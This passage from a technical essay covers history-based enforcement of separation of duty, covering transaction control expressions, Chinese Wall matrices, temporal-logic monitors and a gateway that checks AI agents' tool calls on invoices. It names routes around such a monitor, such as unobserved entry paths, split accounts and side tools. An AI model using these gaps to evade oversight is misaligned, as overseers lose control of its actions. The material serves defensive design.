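| Tom begins to prepare | None | Creates V and puts *prepare* in [Tom, V] |
| Tom completes it | *prepare* is in [Tom, V] | Replaces it with *prepare′* and also puts *prepare′* in [V, V] |
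| Dick begins to approve | *prepare′* is in [V, V] | Removes it and puts *approve* in [Dick, V] |
| Dick completes it | *approve* is in [Dick, V] | Replaces it with *approve′* and also puts *approve′* in [V, V] |
| Harry begins to issue | *approve′* is in [V, V] and *prepare′* is **not** in [Harry, V] | Removes *approve′* from [V, V] and puts *issue* in [Harry, V] |
| Harry completes it | *issue* is in [Harry, V] | Replaces it with *issue′* and also puts *issue′* in [V, V] |

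When Harry begins to issue the cheque, his command removes the bookmark, so another clerk cannot start the same step and issue a second cheque. (This assumes that the system runs each command as a single unit, without letting another command interrupt it.)

Harry's first command enforces the separation of duty. If Tom tried to run it, the system would find *prepare′* in [Tom, V] and refuse. Dick's command has no such test because the example gives each user one role, so a supervisor cannot have prepared the voucher. If supervisors may cover for clerks, the approval command needs the test as well. An anchor becomes the opposite test, so the project leader may agree to a purchase order only if *requisition′* is in that leader's cell.

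The commands do not handle a step that fails. If Harry begins to issue the cheque and his computer breaks down, the bookmark is gone and no other clerk can take over. *Secure Role-Based Workflow Models* (Kandala and Sandhu, 2002) adds an "abort" operation that returns the step to its initial state so that it can be attempted again. But only the user who began a step may complete or abort it, so a company would still need a way to release a step whose user never comes back.

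Votes are cumbersome to translate. In the simplest version, all three supervisors must agree in a single command. To let them approve at different times, the designer must add rights that record how many have approved so far. For the weighted vote, Ammann and Sandhu need separate pairs of commands for three supervisors, for a manager and a supervisor, and for two managers. The number of combinations can grow quickly, but Ammann and Sandhu consider this acceptable in typical cases if software generates the commands.

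#### Testing for a right that is absent

Harry's first command was unusual for its time. Saltzer and Schroeder had endorsed the principle that a system should grant access because a right is present, never because one is absent, and access models generally followed it. Ammann and Sandhu argued informally that separation of duty on individual objects requires testing for both the presence and the absence of rights.

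Sandhu and Ganta (1993), in *On Testing for Absence of Rights in Access Control Models*, showed that a system can in principle avoid testing for the absence of a right. It can store a note that Harry has *not* prepared voucher V, and check for that note instead. But whenever someone creates a voucher, the system must write such a note for every user, and no other command may start until it has written them all. With 500 users and 1,000 new vouchers a day, that is at least 500,000 notes daily for each right. Sandhu and Ganta concluded that absence tests add no power in theory but are useful in practice.

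Tripunitara and Li later reached a different theoretical answer in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, using a stricter standard. They require a translation between two models to preserve the security properties an administrator might want to check, including combinations of them. Absence tests do add power by this standard, because no such translation exists from the model with them to the one without if the administrator can ask about both present and absent rights.

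Absence tests also make a system harder to analyse. Administrators want to know whether a given user could ever obtain a given right over a given object, a question called the *safety problem*. In the most general access-matrix model, no program can answer it for every system. Researchers had since designed restricted models in which the analysis is manageable, but unrestricted absence tests could make it unmanageable again. When a system tests only for the presence of rights, gaining a right never prevents an action. With absence tests, gaining *prepare′* stops Tom from issuing the cheque, so the analysis has to consider which rights people gain and in what order. Ammann and Sandhu note that the safety problem then becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

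Their remedy is to allow absence tests only in commands that software generates from transaction control expressions, and to use the rights in those commands for nothing else. An administrator can then analyse the expressions separately, mostly by reading them. In the voucher example, only clerks can obtain *prepare* and *issue*, and only supervisors can obtain *approve*.

Absence tests also make lost records dangerous. If a monitor searches an ordinary log for an entry by Ana and the entry has been lost, it will let her authorise the invoice. A transaction control expression is safer. If Ana's name disappears from the first line and the role "clerk" is back in its place, the invoice appears not to have been entered. Nobody can go on to the next step, so the work is delayed, but Ana cannot pay her own invoice.

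### An invoice expression for tool calls

Nash and Poland wrote their invoice policy in Sandhu's notation. With tool names in place of their transactions, it becomes:

```
1: enter_invoice • clerk = 1, officer = 1, supervisor = 1;
1: verify_invoice • officer = 1, supervisor = 1;
authorise_payment • supervisor;
```

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho are now the credentials of three agents, and that Ana and Cho have the supervisor role. Once Ana has entered invoice 17 and Ben, a purchasing officer, has verified it, the expression is:

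```
enter_invoice • Ana;
verify_invoice • Ben;
authorise_payment • supervisor;
```

If Ana calls `authorise_payment` with `invoice_id` set to 17, the monitor rejects the call, but it accepts the same call from Cho. This works only if the company designs its tools to suit the expression.

Every call must identify the invoice before the tool runs. If `enter_invoice` assigns the number, the monitor has no invoice to attach an expression to before the call. Ammann and Sandhu's first command avoids this by creating the voucher before anyone fills it in, and a tool that reserves an invoice number could do the same. The system must also recognise duplicates. If an agent enters the same bill as invoices 17 and 18, each gets a new expression, and the company may pay twice without breaking the rule on either. Checking the supplier's reference number would catch this.

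Each step needs its own tool, or at least an argument that identifies the step. If a general `update_record` tool could set an invoice's status to "verified" or "paid", the monitor would have to infer the step from the details of the call. If a single tool verifies and pays an invoice in the same call, a second agent can't act between the two steps.

Sandhu's rule about accounts also applies to tools. Money should leave the company's account only as a side effect of `authorise_payment`. If agents also have a `transfer_money` tool that works without an invoice, Ana can pay her friend directly without violating the expression on invoice 17.

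The tools must also report whether a step was completed. If a step is refused or fails, the role should stay in place so that another agent can try. After a timeout, the payment may have gone through, so the monitor should treat the step as still in progress until it can find out. For this it needs a tool that reports the state of the invoice.

If an agent can edit the price after Ben has verified an invoice, his verification no longer covers the current version. The accounts system could number each version of an invoice, and `verify_invoice` and `authorise_payment` could both include that number. Cho's payment would then go through only if Ben had verified the same version. The call or the invoice record should also identify the supplier, so that the monitor can stop an agent that added a supplier from authorising payments to that supplier.

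A name in the expression is only as reliable as the login behind it. Ammann and Sandhu require assurance that an approval reflects the supervisor's own instructions and not those of an attacker. Sandhu complained in 1990 that commercial products such as IBM's RACF could not guarantee the identities they recorded. A credential can establish that a call came from Ben's agent, but not that Ben's agent is independent of Ana's. (For steps that programs decide, Sandhu wanted to separate the programmers.)

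Finally, the company has to choose where to store the expression. If a gateway stores it, the gateway will not record a verification that a human officer makes on the accounts system's own screen, and it will then refuse a legitimate payment. If the accounts system stores the expression with the invoice and checks it however a request arrives, the officer's work and the agents' calls go into the same history.

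## Checking a request against the whole history

A transaction control expression stores the history of only one object. To enforce a rule that Tom and Harry may issue at most five of each other's cheques a month, a monitor needs a history that covers every principal and object. Two researchers described such a history in 1989, for a problem in finance.

### The Chinese Wall matrix

Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised the rule that a market analyst with inside information about one company must not advise its competitors. The analyst's firm therefore keeps a separate set of files on each company and groups competing companies into the same *conflict-of-interest class*. A new analyst may read any company's files, but after that may not read the files of any other company in the same class. Someone who has read Oil Company A's files may still read Bank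 A's, but not Oil Company B's.

To apply the rule, the system keeps a matrix N with a row for each user and a column for each file. N(u, c) is true if user u has ever had access to file c. The system lets u read file r exactly when every file c that u has already accessed satisfies

company(c) = company(r) or class(c) ≠ class(r)

It then sets N(u, r) to true. Every cell starts as false, so a new analyst's first request always succeeds.

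Brewer and Nash compared this with the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard model of military computer security, which decides access from fixed labels on people and files. Suppose an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over the work on one of the companies. This is safe only if the colleague has never read a competitor's files. The manager can check that in the matrix, which records what the colleague has read, but not from the labels, which list only what the colleague may read.

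The rule can also leave a firm with nobody allowed to read about a particular company. In one of Brewer and Nash's examples, five analysts each serve a different car maker, but all five choose to read about Oil Company A, so nobody is left who may read about Oil Company B.

Each row of the matrix has to belong to a person. Brewer and Nash warn against giving a separate row to each combination of user and program, because one analyst could then read both oil companies' files by opening them in different programs. Ana could do the same with two agents if each had its own row.

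A Chinese Wall limits what one person may combine, but it doesn't require a second person to finish a task. Separation of duty also depends on what someone did to an object, since entering an invoice and authorising it are different steps. Simon and Zurko therefore added actions as a third dimension, which gives the grid of principals, actions and objects described earlier.

The grid was meant as a concept, and few systems would store it literally. With 1,000 principals, 10 actions and a million invoices, it has 10 billion cells, which take up 1.25 gigabytes at one bit each. If each invoice goes through five events, at most 5 million of those cells contain a yes. A list of the yes entries holds the same information in far less space.

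### Adage's rules for a purchase order

Simon and Zurko designed the grid for Adage, a toolkit for controlling access in distributed applications. An Adage rule names a team of users, an action and a set of targets, and may add a condition on the history. HASDONE is true if a specified person, or anyone in a specified relation to the requester, has performed an action on the target, and NEVERDID is true if they have not.

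Let C be the team that creates purchase orders and A the team that approves them. The earlier policy of one creator and two approvers then takes three rules:

| Who | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| C | Create the order | None |
| A | Approve it | OTHER(C) HASDONE create, and THIS USER NEVERDID approve |
| A or C | Ship it | ANY(C) HASDONE create, and 2FROM(A) HASDONE approve |

Suppose Ana belongs to both teams and creates an order. If she asks to approve it, Adage rejects the request, because OTHER(C) excludes her and no other creator has acted. Ben can approve it once, but a second attempt fails the NEVERDID condition. After Cho has also approved the order, any member of either team may ship it. Adage rejects a request if no rule applies to it. If several rules apply, the request must satisfy all of them.

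OTHER(C) uses the wording that permits re-signing. An office that wants to bar Ana even after Ben has created the order again can add NEVERDID create as a condition.

A HASDONE condition also stays true permanently once someone has met it. Ben's approval of an order still counts if a clerk later changes the price. Simon and Zurko acknowledge that Adage's simple sequences cannot express the branches and loops of richer workflow systems.

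### Histories of programs instead of people

Other researchers applied histories to programs. In the 1990s, web browsers began to run small programs downloaded from sites the user had no reason to trust. The usual defence was to deny these programs almost everything, including access to local files. In *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998) proposed basing a program's permissions on what it had already done. Under one of their rules, a program may read local files only if it has never opened a network connection, and may open a connection only if it has never read a local file. This prevents the program from reading a file and sending its contents away.

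Deeds, the Java system built by Edjlali and colleagues, can apply this rule with two yes-or-no values instead of searching a log. One records "has tried to read a file" and the other "has tried to open a connection". They expected simple logging to be too slow because typical Java programs crossed from one protection domain to another about 30,000 times per second of processor time. Every policy they considered could be reduced to a few counters, lists or values of this kind. In a test that repeatedly opened and closed files, ten such checks added 4.3% to the running time.

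Deeds records what a program *tried* to do, which is a sensible precaution against hostile code. Recording attempts this way would be a mistake in an accounts office, where a failed attempt to enter an invoice should not count as entering it.

Deeds also keeps a separate history for each program, which it identifies by a fingerprint computed from all the program's downloaded code. This would not enforce separation of duty correctly. Ana could enter an invoice with one program and authorise it with another, and if Ana and Ben used the same program, her entry would stop him from authorising the invoice.

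Edjlali and colleagues mention that a policy could require three out of five named individuals to make the same request within a set time, with the recent requests as the history. A mechanism designed for programs can therefore also be used for separation of duty, provided that the history identifies people.

#### Rights that depend on earlier code

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) uses history differently, for systems where trusted code runs alongside untrusted code. Java and Microsoft's .NET relied on *stack inspection* for protection. When a piece of code tries to delete a file, the system checks the chain of calls still in progress and grants only the rights that every piece of code in the chain has.

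Suppose A calls B, B finishes, and A then calls C, which deletes a file. B is no longer in the chain, so its lack of rights doesn't matter. But B may have changed the name of the file that C is about to delete. Abadi and Fournet's remedy is to update the current rights whenever a piece of code runs:

new current rights = old current rights ∩ rights of the code now running

If A and C may read and delete files but B may only read them, C's rights are {read, delete} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, delete} = {read}, so C's attempt to delete a file fails. The system can store this result in one variable without keeping a log. Trusted code can explicitly restore its own lost rights, preferably after checking what B returned.

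Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann say this approach is safe but object that it may block code that has proper authority. For example, C loses the right to delete even if B only formatted a date.

When rights depend on which code has run, B's involvement takes rights away from C, because B might have corrupted the work. In separation of duty, a second participant has the opposite effect, and Ana can legitimately pay invoice 17 because Ben was involved in it. A history of which code has run can limit the damage from a manipulated agent, but it cannot provide the second person required for an invoice.

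*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, which enforces rules on program histories from inside the Linux kernel. In one example, an intruder reads a private login key, connects to another machine and then tries to start a command. Each step is common in legitimate programs, so BPFence stops the process only at the third step, after it has recorded the first two. It keeps one history per process in this example, and Galletta assumes that attackers do not evade a rule by splitting the steps among several processes. The equivalent assumption would be unsafe for separation of duty, because Ana has good reason to split her steps between two accounts.

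### The invoice rule in temporal logic

HASDONE and NEVERDID cover many rules but leave out timing and cancellation. *Temporal logic* adds both. It has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus operators that refer to other moments:

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ◆φ | Once | φ is true now or was true at some earlier point |
| φ S ψ | Since | ψ was true at some point, and φ has been true ever since |
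| □φ | Always | φ is true now and at every later point |

Suppose a company decides that whoever authorises an invoice must never have entered it, and that someone else must have. The rule is:

□ ∀p ∀i. authorise(p, i) → ¬◆enter(p, i) ∧ ∃q. ◆enter(q, i)

In words, whenever a principal p authorises an invoice i, p has never entered i, and some principal q has. The formula does not need a separate condition that p and q are different, because q has entered the invoice and p has not.

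The logic is *first-order* because p, q and i are variables that stand for any principal or invoice. Without variables, the company would need a separate formula for every pair of employee and invoice. With 500 employees and a million invoices, that is 500 million formulas, and each new invoice would add 500 more.

"Since" can express the rule that defeated HASDONE. To require a verification that covers the current version of the invoice, the company adds this condition on payment:

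∃r. (¬∃s. edit(s, i)) S verify(r, i)

The condition is that some principal r has verified the invoice and nobody has edited it since. If Ana changes the price, the condition becomes false until someone verifies the invoice again.

*Metric* temporal logic attaches a time limit to each operator, so ◆[0, 30 days] means "at some point in the last 30 days". *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) uses metric first-order temporal logic with counts and other calculations added, which can express the monthly limit on Tom and Harry. Dogwood, which applies temporal policies to Amazon's agent gateway, uses the same logic.

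Other tools for agents lack these operators. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) introduces FORGE, which checks each action an agent proposes against the execution history before the action takes effect. Its rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules over stored facts. A Datalog rule can establish that Ana entered an invoice, but Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so whoever writes a rule with a deadline has to handle the timestamps by hand. The paper lists temporal operators as a future extension.

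### Answering the next request from a small table

A monitor can check the invoice rule without rereading the whole log at every request. ◆φ ("once φ") is true now exactly when φ is true now or ◆φ was true one step ago. The monitor can therefore store whether ◆φ is true and update that value with each event.

For the invoice rule, the answer is a table E of pairs. The pair (p, i) is in E if p has ever entered invoice i. The monitor does two things:

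- When p successfully enters invoice i, it adds (p, i) to E.
- When p asks to authorise invoice i, it allows the request if (p, i) is not in E and at least one other pair in E contains i.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho all hold the permissions they need, and E starts empty.

| Request | Pairs in E for that invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana enters 17 | None | Allow, and add (Ana, 17) |
| Ben enters 18 | None | Allow, and add (Ben, 18) |
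| Ana authorises 17 | (Ana, 17) | Refuse, because she entered it |
| Ana authorises 18 | (Ben, 18) | Allow |
| Cho authorises 17 | (Ana, 17) | Allow |
| Cho authorises 19 | None | Refuse, because nobody has entered it |

An agent should respond differently to the two refusals. Ana can never authorise invoice 17 under this rule, so her agent should hand the task to someone else. Cho can authorise invoice 19 once another person enters it, so Cho's agent can wait and try again.

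If the monitor sorts E by invoice, each check involves only the few pairs for one invoice, no matter how long the log is. Entering the same invoice twice adds nothing to E, since the pair is already there.

The monitor also needs a table for "since", which for the verification condition is a table V of verified invoices. It adds the pair (r, i) when r verifies invoice i and removes every pair for i when someone edits the invoice. A more complicated rule needs one table for each "once" or "since" it contains, and the monitor combines the results from these tables with "and", "or" and "not".

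EnfGuard, Hublet and colleagues' tool, stores the answers as decision trees instead of tables. After the first two requests above, the tree for ◆enter(p, i) might first branch on the invoice, with one branch for 17, one for 18 and one for every other value. Under 17 it branches again, with "true" for Ana and "false" for everyone else. These catch-all branches let a small tree cover unlimited names and invoices, including ones that don't exist yet. This helps with conditions such as ¬◆enter(p, i), which is true of almost every possible pair and would need an infinite table.

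### When the monitor may delete an entry

The monitor can safely delete an entry once no future request could depend on it. Under the invoice rule as written, that never happens, because the formula leaves out something people know, that a paid invoice is finished. If Ana asked in ten years to authorise invoice 17, the monitor would still need the entry (Ana, 17) to refuse her for the right reason.

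The company can put it in. If `close(i)` is the event that ends an invoice's life, it can replace ◆enter(p, i) with

(¬close(i)) S enter(p, i)

and do the same for q. Now an entry counts only while the invoice remains open, and the monitor deletes every pair for invoice 17 when it closes. If anyone later asks to authorise invoice 17, the monitor refuses, because as far as it can tell nobody has entered it.

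Deleting only some of the pairs for an invoice would be dangerous. If Ana and Ben have both entered invoice 17, and the monitor deletes Ana's pair to save space but keeps Ben's, Ana can pay an invoice she entered. A closed invoice also has to stay closed. If an officer reopens invoice 17 for a partial correction, the record of Ana's original entry is gone, just as it is when a monitor resets a field on Nash and Poland's label.

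A time limit is another way to keep the table small. With ◆[0, 30 days], the monitor stores the latest time with each pair and drops the pair after 30 days. But the limit has to go in the right places. Suppose the company applies it only to the first condition:

¬◆[0, 30 days] enter(p, i) ∧ ∃q. ◆enter(q, i)

Ana enters invoice 17 on 1 June and waits until 2 July to pay it. She meets the first condition because she hasn't entered the invoice in the last 30 days, and her own entry meets the second, which requires only that someone has entered it at some point. If the time limit applies to both conditions, her entry expires and another person has to enter the invoice again before she can pay it.

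Some histories should never expire. Brewer and Nash's matrix records whether an analyst has ever had access to a file, because the analyst still knows what was in the file after closing it.

### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a system's steps and stop the system just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can use the past steps and the next one, but not the steps after that. Schneider proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. If a run of the system breaks such a rule, it has done so by a definite point, and no later step can undo the violation.

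In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after reading a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this, "no file read" and "file read". The first file read moves it to the second state, where it allows everything except sending.

The invoice rule is also a safety property, because once Ana has paid an invoice she entered, no later event can make the payment comply. The rule "Someone must eventually verify every invoice" is not a safety property. A monitor could never detect a violation of it, since Ben might still verify invoice 17 however long it has waited.

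"Someone must verify every invoice within three days" is a safety property, because on the fourth day the violation is final. Yet a monitor that can only refuse requests can't enforce it, because there is no request to refuse when the third day ends without a verification. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains this limit by dividing actions into those a monitor can *control*, meaning prevent, and those it can only *observe*, such as the passing of time.

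A monitor can therefore enforce a rule by refusing actions only if it controls every action that could violate the rule. Suppose the monitor sits at a gateway through which all payment calls pass, while human officers enter and verify some invoices on the accounts system's own screen. The monitor receives a record of the officers' work but cannot stop it.

| Rule | Where a violation happens | Can the gateway enforce it? |
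|---|---|---|
| Nobody authorises an invoice they entered | At the payment call | Yes |
| Nobody authorises an invoice that no one has verified | At the payment call | Yes |
| Nobody verifies an invoice they entered | Sometimes on the accounts screen | Not always |
| Someone verifies each invoice within three days | When the third day ends | No |

The company can change the third rule to one that the gateway can enforce. Under the new rule, nobody may authorise an invoice unless someone who did not enter it has verified it. The gateway still cannot prevent an officer from entering and verifying the same invoice on the accounts screen, but it can block the payment. Basin and colleagues similarly note that most monitors cannot prevent an administrator from assigning a role, but can take the change into account when deciding a later request.

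Software can check for this problem before a rule takes effect. Some Linux kernel hooks run before an operation and can block it, while others run afterwards and can only report it. BPFence's compiler rejects any rule that would need one of the later hooks to block an operation. Galletta contrasts this with tools that silently accept a rule they cannot enforce. An agent gateway could apply the same test to rules about tools that agents can reach without going through the gateway.

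#### Why a monitor cannot supply a missing approval

Some monitors, such as EnfGuard, can refuse requests and can also cause certain events when no request has arrived. Hublet and colleagues show how EnfGuard enforces a rule that every event A must be followed by an event B within 30 time units. If EnfGuard can cause B, it waits until the deadline is about to pass and then triggers B.

In the invoice example, B would be a verification. A monitor with access to the tools could call `verify_invoice` on the third day, and the log would then comply with the rule, but nobody would have checked the loading bay. Ben's approval is valuable because he checks independently, and the monitor can only produce a record of such a check.

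The monitor should therefore cause only events that are worth having no matter who triggers them, such as a reminder to Ben or the cancellation of the invoice. Such a monitor can enforce the rule "Within three days, either someone verifies the invoice or the monitor cancels it."

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies this theory to safeguards on AI systems. It adds a second limit, that a safeguard can base its decisions only on the information it observes. If Ana enters invoice 17 by a route the monitor doesn't observe, (Ana, 17) never reaches the table. If Ben then enters the invoice again through the gateway, the monitor will let Ana pay it, even though it fully controls the payment call.

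#### Sound and transparent enforcement

Basin and colleagues expect a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that it prevents every violation, and *transparent*, meaning that it never interferes with work that follows the rule. A monitor that refused every payment would be sound for the invoice rule but not transparent. A monitor that uses the table E is both, as long as the table is complete. For the history-based rule on three steps, Crampton's blacklists can be sound but not transparent.

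For more complicated rules, it can be hard even to tell whether sound enforcement is possible. No program can decide this for every formula in first-order temporal logic. EnfGuard therefore builds on a restricted form of the logic in which a formula's structure guarantees that the tool can enforce it. As a result, it may reject some enforceable formulas.

### Speed and memory

Crampton suspected in 2003 that keeping a full history would be too slow for large systems. Measurements of recent tools suggest that speed is no longer a serious obstacle for rules like the invoice rule. Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on six benchmarks of real and synthetic policies and logs. It enforced the policies at rates of up to 1,000 to 10,000 events per second and ran up to 30 times faster than earlier work.

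A company that handles 10,000 invoices a day, with three steps each, produces 30,000 events. At 1,000 events per second, EnfGuard would process them in 30 seconds. The same rate would be enough for 10,000 agents that each make one tool call every ten seconds. EnfGuard can also handle policies far more demanding than the invoice rule, such as one that raises an alert when the number of unplanned server reboots in a data centre over 30 minutes is a statistical outlier.

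These rates are for a stream of events, so they don't show how long one agent would wait for an answer. Speed also depends on how a tool stores its history. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, FORGE would handle long tasks better if it updated its earlier conclusions with each new event, as the table E does. The paper leaves this for future work and notes that such updating adds its own overhead.

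The memory needed depends mostly on how many entries the monitor must keep. A pair with a timestamp takes roughly 40 bytes, assuming 16 bytes each for the name and invoice number and 8 for the time. A million open invoices with three pairs each would need 120 megabytes, not counting any index. If the company never deleted anything, 10,000 invoices a day would add about 440 megabytes a year, and an ordinary server could hold decades of these entries in memory.

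## Why business systems rarely enforced these rules at run time

In 1990, few business systems would have stopped Ana from paying an invoice she had entered. Storage and speed were not serious obstacles even then, since Nash and Poland found that year that their labels added little overhead. The first researchers to work on the problem disagreed about how hard it was.

### Three hard problems, and two replies

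In a workshop paper printed in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989), Clark and Wilson explained why they found dynamic separation difficult. The simple method was to give each person fixed steps. They thought tracking who had done each step might suit real offices better, but that it raised "several hard problems". Someone has to define the valid sequences of steps and encode which steps need different people. The system must also keep a record of each task in progress and work out which task a new step belongs to.

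Matching steps to tasks is the hardest part for an operating system. A purchasing department may have hundreds of open invoices. When Ana starts the payment program, the operating system can identify her and the program, but it cannot determine that the payment is for invoice 17. Clark and Wilson therefore made dynamic separation optional in their proposed criteria for rating secure systems, writing "we do not know how to do this" about building it into the operating system. They knew that an application could do it, and mentioned one at IBM that implemented some of the ideas.

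Sandhu replied that the requirement was "not terribly difficult" but needed new mechanisms, and Nash and Poland that a system could meet it efficiently. Their designs answer all three problems:

| Problem | Sandhu's expression | Nash and Poland's label |
|---|---|---|
| Define the valid sequences | Lists the steps in order | Marks each type of transaction as done, not yet done or not permitted |
| Encode who must differ | Requires a new person for each step, apart from marked exceptions | Allows each name in only one field |
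| Match a step to a task | Belongs to one voucher | Belongs to one object |

Both sides could be right, because they were mostly discussing different layers of software. Clark and Wilson wanted a general mechanism in the operating system that would need little help from the application. In the other two designs, the application identifies the object and the step, which makes the check easy.

Sandhu blamed the lack of enforcement on database and operating systems, which offered so little support that programmers had to build the machinery from scratch for every application. Nash and Poland instead pointed to the US government's criteria for secure computers. They had seen a commercial system in which each transaction identified the user who had started it and made the check itself. This worked, but on a strict reading of the criteria, every such transaction became part of the trusted core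 that evaluators had to examine. A supplier who wanted an official rating therefore had a reason to leave the check out.

### Obstacles in ordinary offices

Business systems still lacked a shared mechanism for enforcing these rules well after 1990. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999), in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, found that commercial workflow products, which pass tasks from one employee to the next, could assign tasks to roles but did not support separation of duty. Programmers had to write the rules into the code of individual tasks, where they were very hard to manage. A company that changed its policy on verifying invoices would have had to find and edit every affected task. The industry had not agreed on a common design either. According to Perelson (2001), in *SoDA*, the Workflow Management Coalition had begun work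 on security specifications but left software makers to decide how to implement them.

Scattered records were a second obstacle, even for companies that ran most of their business on one product. *Enterprise resource planning* (ERP) software, such as SAP, handles purchasing, stock and accounts in a single system. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi reconstructed the history of purchases at a European financial company from its SAP data. The events were spread over many tables, and turning them into a usable log took considerable manual work. Some companies also switch off part of the logging to save computing power.

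Standard static rules can also miss conflicts when a company has several systems. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues point out in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* that these rules assume one system controls every role assignment. If the purchasing and payment systems have separate administrators, Ana can be a clerk in one and a supervisor in the other without either system detecting a conflict.

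It can also be unclear what counts as the same object. At the company that Jans and colleagues studied, employees signed and released whole purchase orders, but each payment referred to a single order line. Only some delivery records referred to the matching invoice. The researchers had to choose whether to follow the order, the order line, the invoice or the invoice line, and they chose the order line.

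A monitor would also have to choose what counts as the object, and the choice affects who may act. Suppose one order has a line for paper and a line for printers. Ana releases the order and then records that the printers have arrived. She has taken two steps on the same object if the object is the order, but if it is the line, her release counts against her only if the system copies it to both lines. Treating the whole order as one object can be too strict, however. If Ben records the arrival of the paper, he can no longer pay for the printers, although he had nothing to do with their delivery.

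The computer systems themselves could not reliably identify their users. Clark and Wilson warned that one person could defeat separation of duty by sharing a password or leaving it on display, because another user could then act as two people. They recommended a physical device that answers a challenge from the computer. An employee can still lend the device, but then has to do without it. Even a good login does not stop someone else from taking over the keyboard later, and Jans and colleagues note that an employee rarely has to log in again before each entry.

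Businesses also needed to make exceptions to the rules. Sandhu, like Nash and Poland, expected staff to look for ways round a control that was too rigid. ERP suppliers dealt with this by making many controls adjustable. Jans and colleagues accept that efficient work requires this flexibility, but it means a control that is on when an auditor tests it may have been off the month before.

None of these obstacles shows that the rules were impossible to enforce. Most of them made enforcement expensive, because each company had to connect its records, agree on its objects and write its own checks. Weak logins and adjustable controls made enforcement less reliable even after a company had paid for it.

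### Enforcement in workflow software

Workflow software avoids much of this overhead because it already records which task each step belongs to. It starts a new *instance* of the process for each purchase and assigns the steps one at a time. Bertino and colleagues give the example of a tax refund. A clerk prepares a cheque, two managers decide whether to approve it, and a third manager collects their decisions. A different clerk then issues or cancels the cheque.

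Their planner, which looks for ways to finish the task under the rules, first runs before the process starts. If only one manager is available for the two approvals, it can report the problem before a clerk wastes time on the cheque. Other rules depend on what happens later, such as one that bars a person from a task after they have failed at it more than four times. The software therefore also needs a history of who did what.

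The design requires a company to divide its work into a fixed sequence of tasks, list the roles allowed to do each task, and estimate how many times each task will run. The estimate need not be exact, because the planner can run again when something unexpected happens, but a poor estimate leads to more replanning.

*Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (Botha and Eloff, 2001) describes a purchasing process in which an accountant checks that funds are available and a manager approves large orders. When an order reaches the approval step, the workflow engine removes the order's creator from the list of possible approvers. The software checks again when someone tries to start the task, since the list may be out of date by then. It also grants the permission to approve only while that person is doing the task.

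If a manager's permission to approve orders were permanent instead of temporary, the manager could bypass the engine and approve an order directly in the purchasing application. The application therefore has to let the engine grant and withdraw permissions.

Like Ahn and Sandhu's language, Botha and Eloff's design also lets a company declare that two *users* conflict, for example because they are brothers.

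These two papers present designs, so they show what workflow software could do, not how many companies used it this way. Some research also left out run-time enforcement. For example, Perelson's dissertation, which Botha supervised, includes a way to specify both static and dynamic rules but enforces only the static ones. BPEL4People, a later industry standard for human tasks, did support the basic dynamic rule by letting a workflow exclude people who had done earlier tasks in the same instance.

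### Separation of duty as a separate service

Burri, Karjoth and Basin (2010), in *Separation of Duties as a Service*, moved the check out of the workflow engine altogether. They connected three programs: IBM's commercial workflow engine, a directory of users and roles, and a new monitor that stores the rules and the history. Each task goes through the following steps:

1. The engine creates the task and asks the directory who has a suitable role.
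2. A plug-in sends those names and their roles to the monitor, along with identifiers for the workflow and the instance.
3. The monitor removes anyone whose participation would break the rule, and the engine offers the task to the rest.
4. When someone accepts the task, the engine reports this to the monitor, which adds that person and their current roles to the history.

The company can change a rule in the monitor without editing the workflow. This requires the engine to let outside software filter the list of candidates and to report who accepts each task. If an engine has no suitable plug-in interface, the company could intercept the directory's reply instead.

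Burri and colleagues tested the system on a seven-task process for dispensing drugs in a hospital. Pharmacists could not approve drugs for themselves, and the person who checked the patient's privacy could take no other part in the process. In one run, the patient was Dave, a pharmacist, and no other pharmacist was available. The researchers gave Alice the pharmacist's role while the process was running, and she approved the drugs. The monitor could handle the change because it received people's current roles with each request.

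Over ten runs, the call to filter the candidates took an average of 189 to 227 milliseconds, depending on the task, and the call to report who had accepted it took 199 to 216. Most of this was the time needed to send the data. The monitor's own calculation for the filtering call rose from 3 milliseconds at the first task to 45 at the seventh, because its rule language is general enough that the work can grow exponentially with the number of people involved. Burri and colleagues put the total overhead below 10%, compared with the several seconds the engine already needed for each task. (In the fastest case they report, it would be nearer 13%.)

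The prototype could not handle abandoned or suspended tasks, and it assumed that steps in the same instance did not overlap. Its rules also described the group of people who took part in an instance, such as "a pharmacist and a different person who is a nurse", without specifying who did which task. But a company that wants to stop whoever entered an invoice from authorising it needs a rule about those two steps.

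Even so, the experiment is good evidence that run-time enforcement was practical, since it worked with a widely used commercial product and added less than half a second per task. Burri and colleagues still note that companies usually prefer static checks, which are simpler and easier to add to existing systems.

### Checks beforehand and searches afterwards

In ERP software, the usual static check compares each user's permissions with a list of forbidden combinations, such as releasing orders and recording deliveries. An administrator can run it before granting a permission and periodically afterwards. The check depends on the company keeping its permissions up to date. Burri and colleagues cite the example of Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion. Kerviel had exploited permissions that the bank failed to revoke after he changed jobs.

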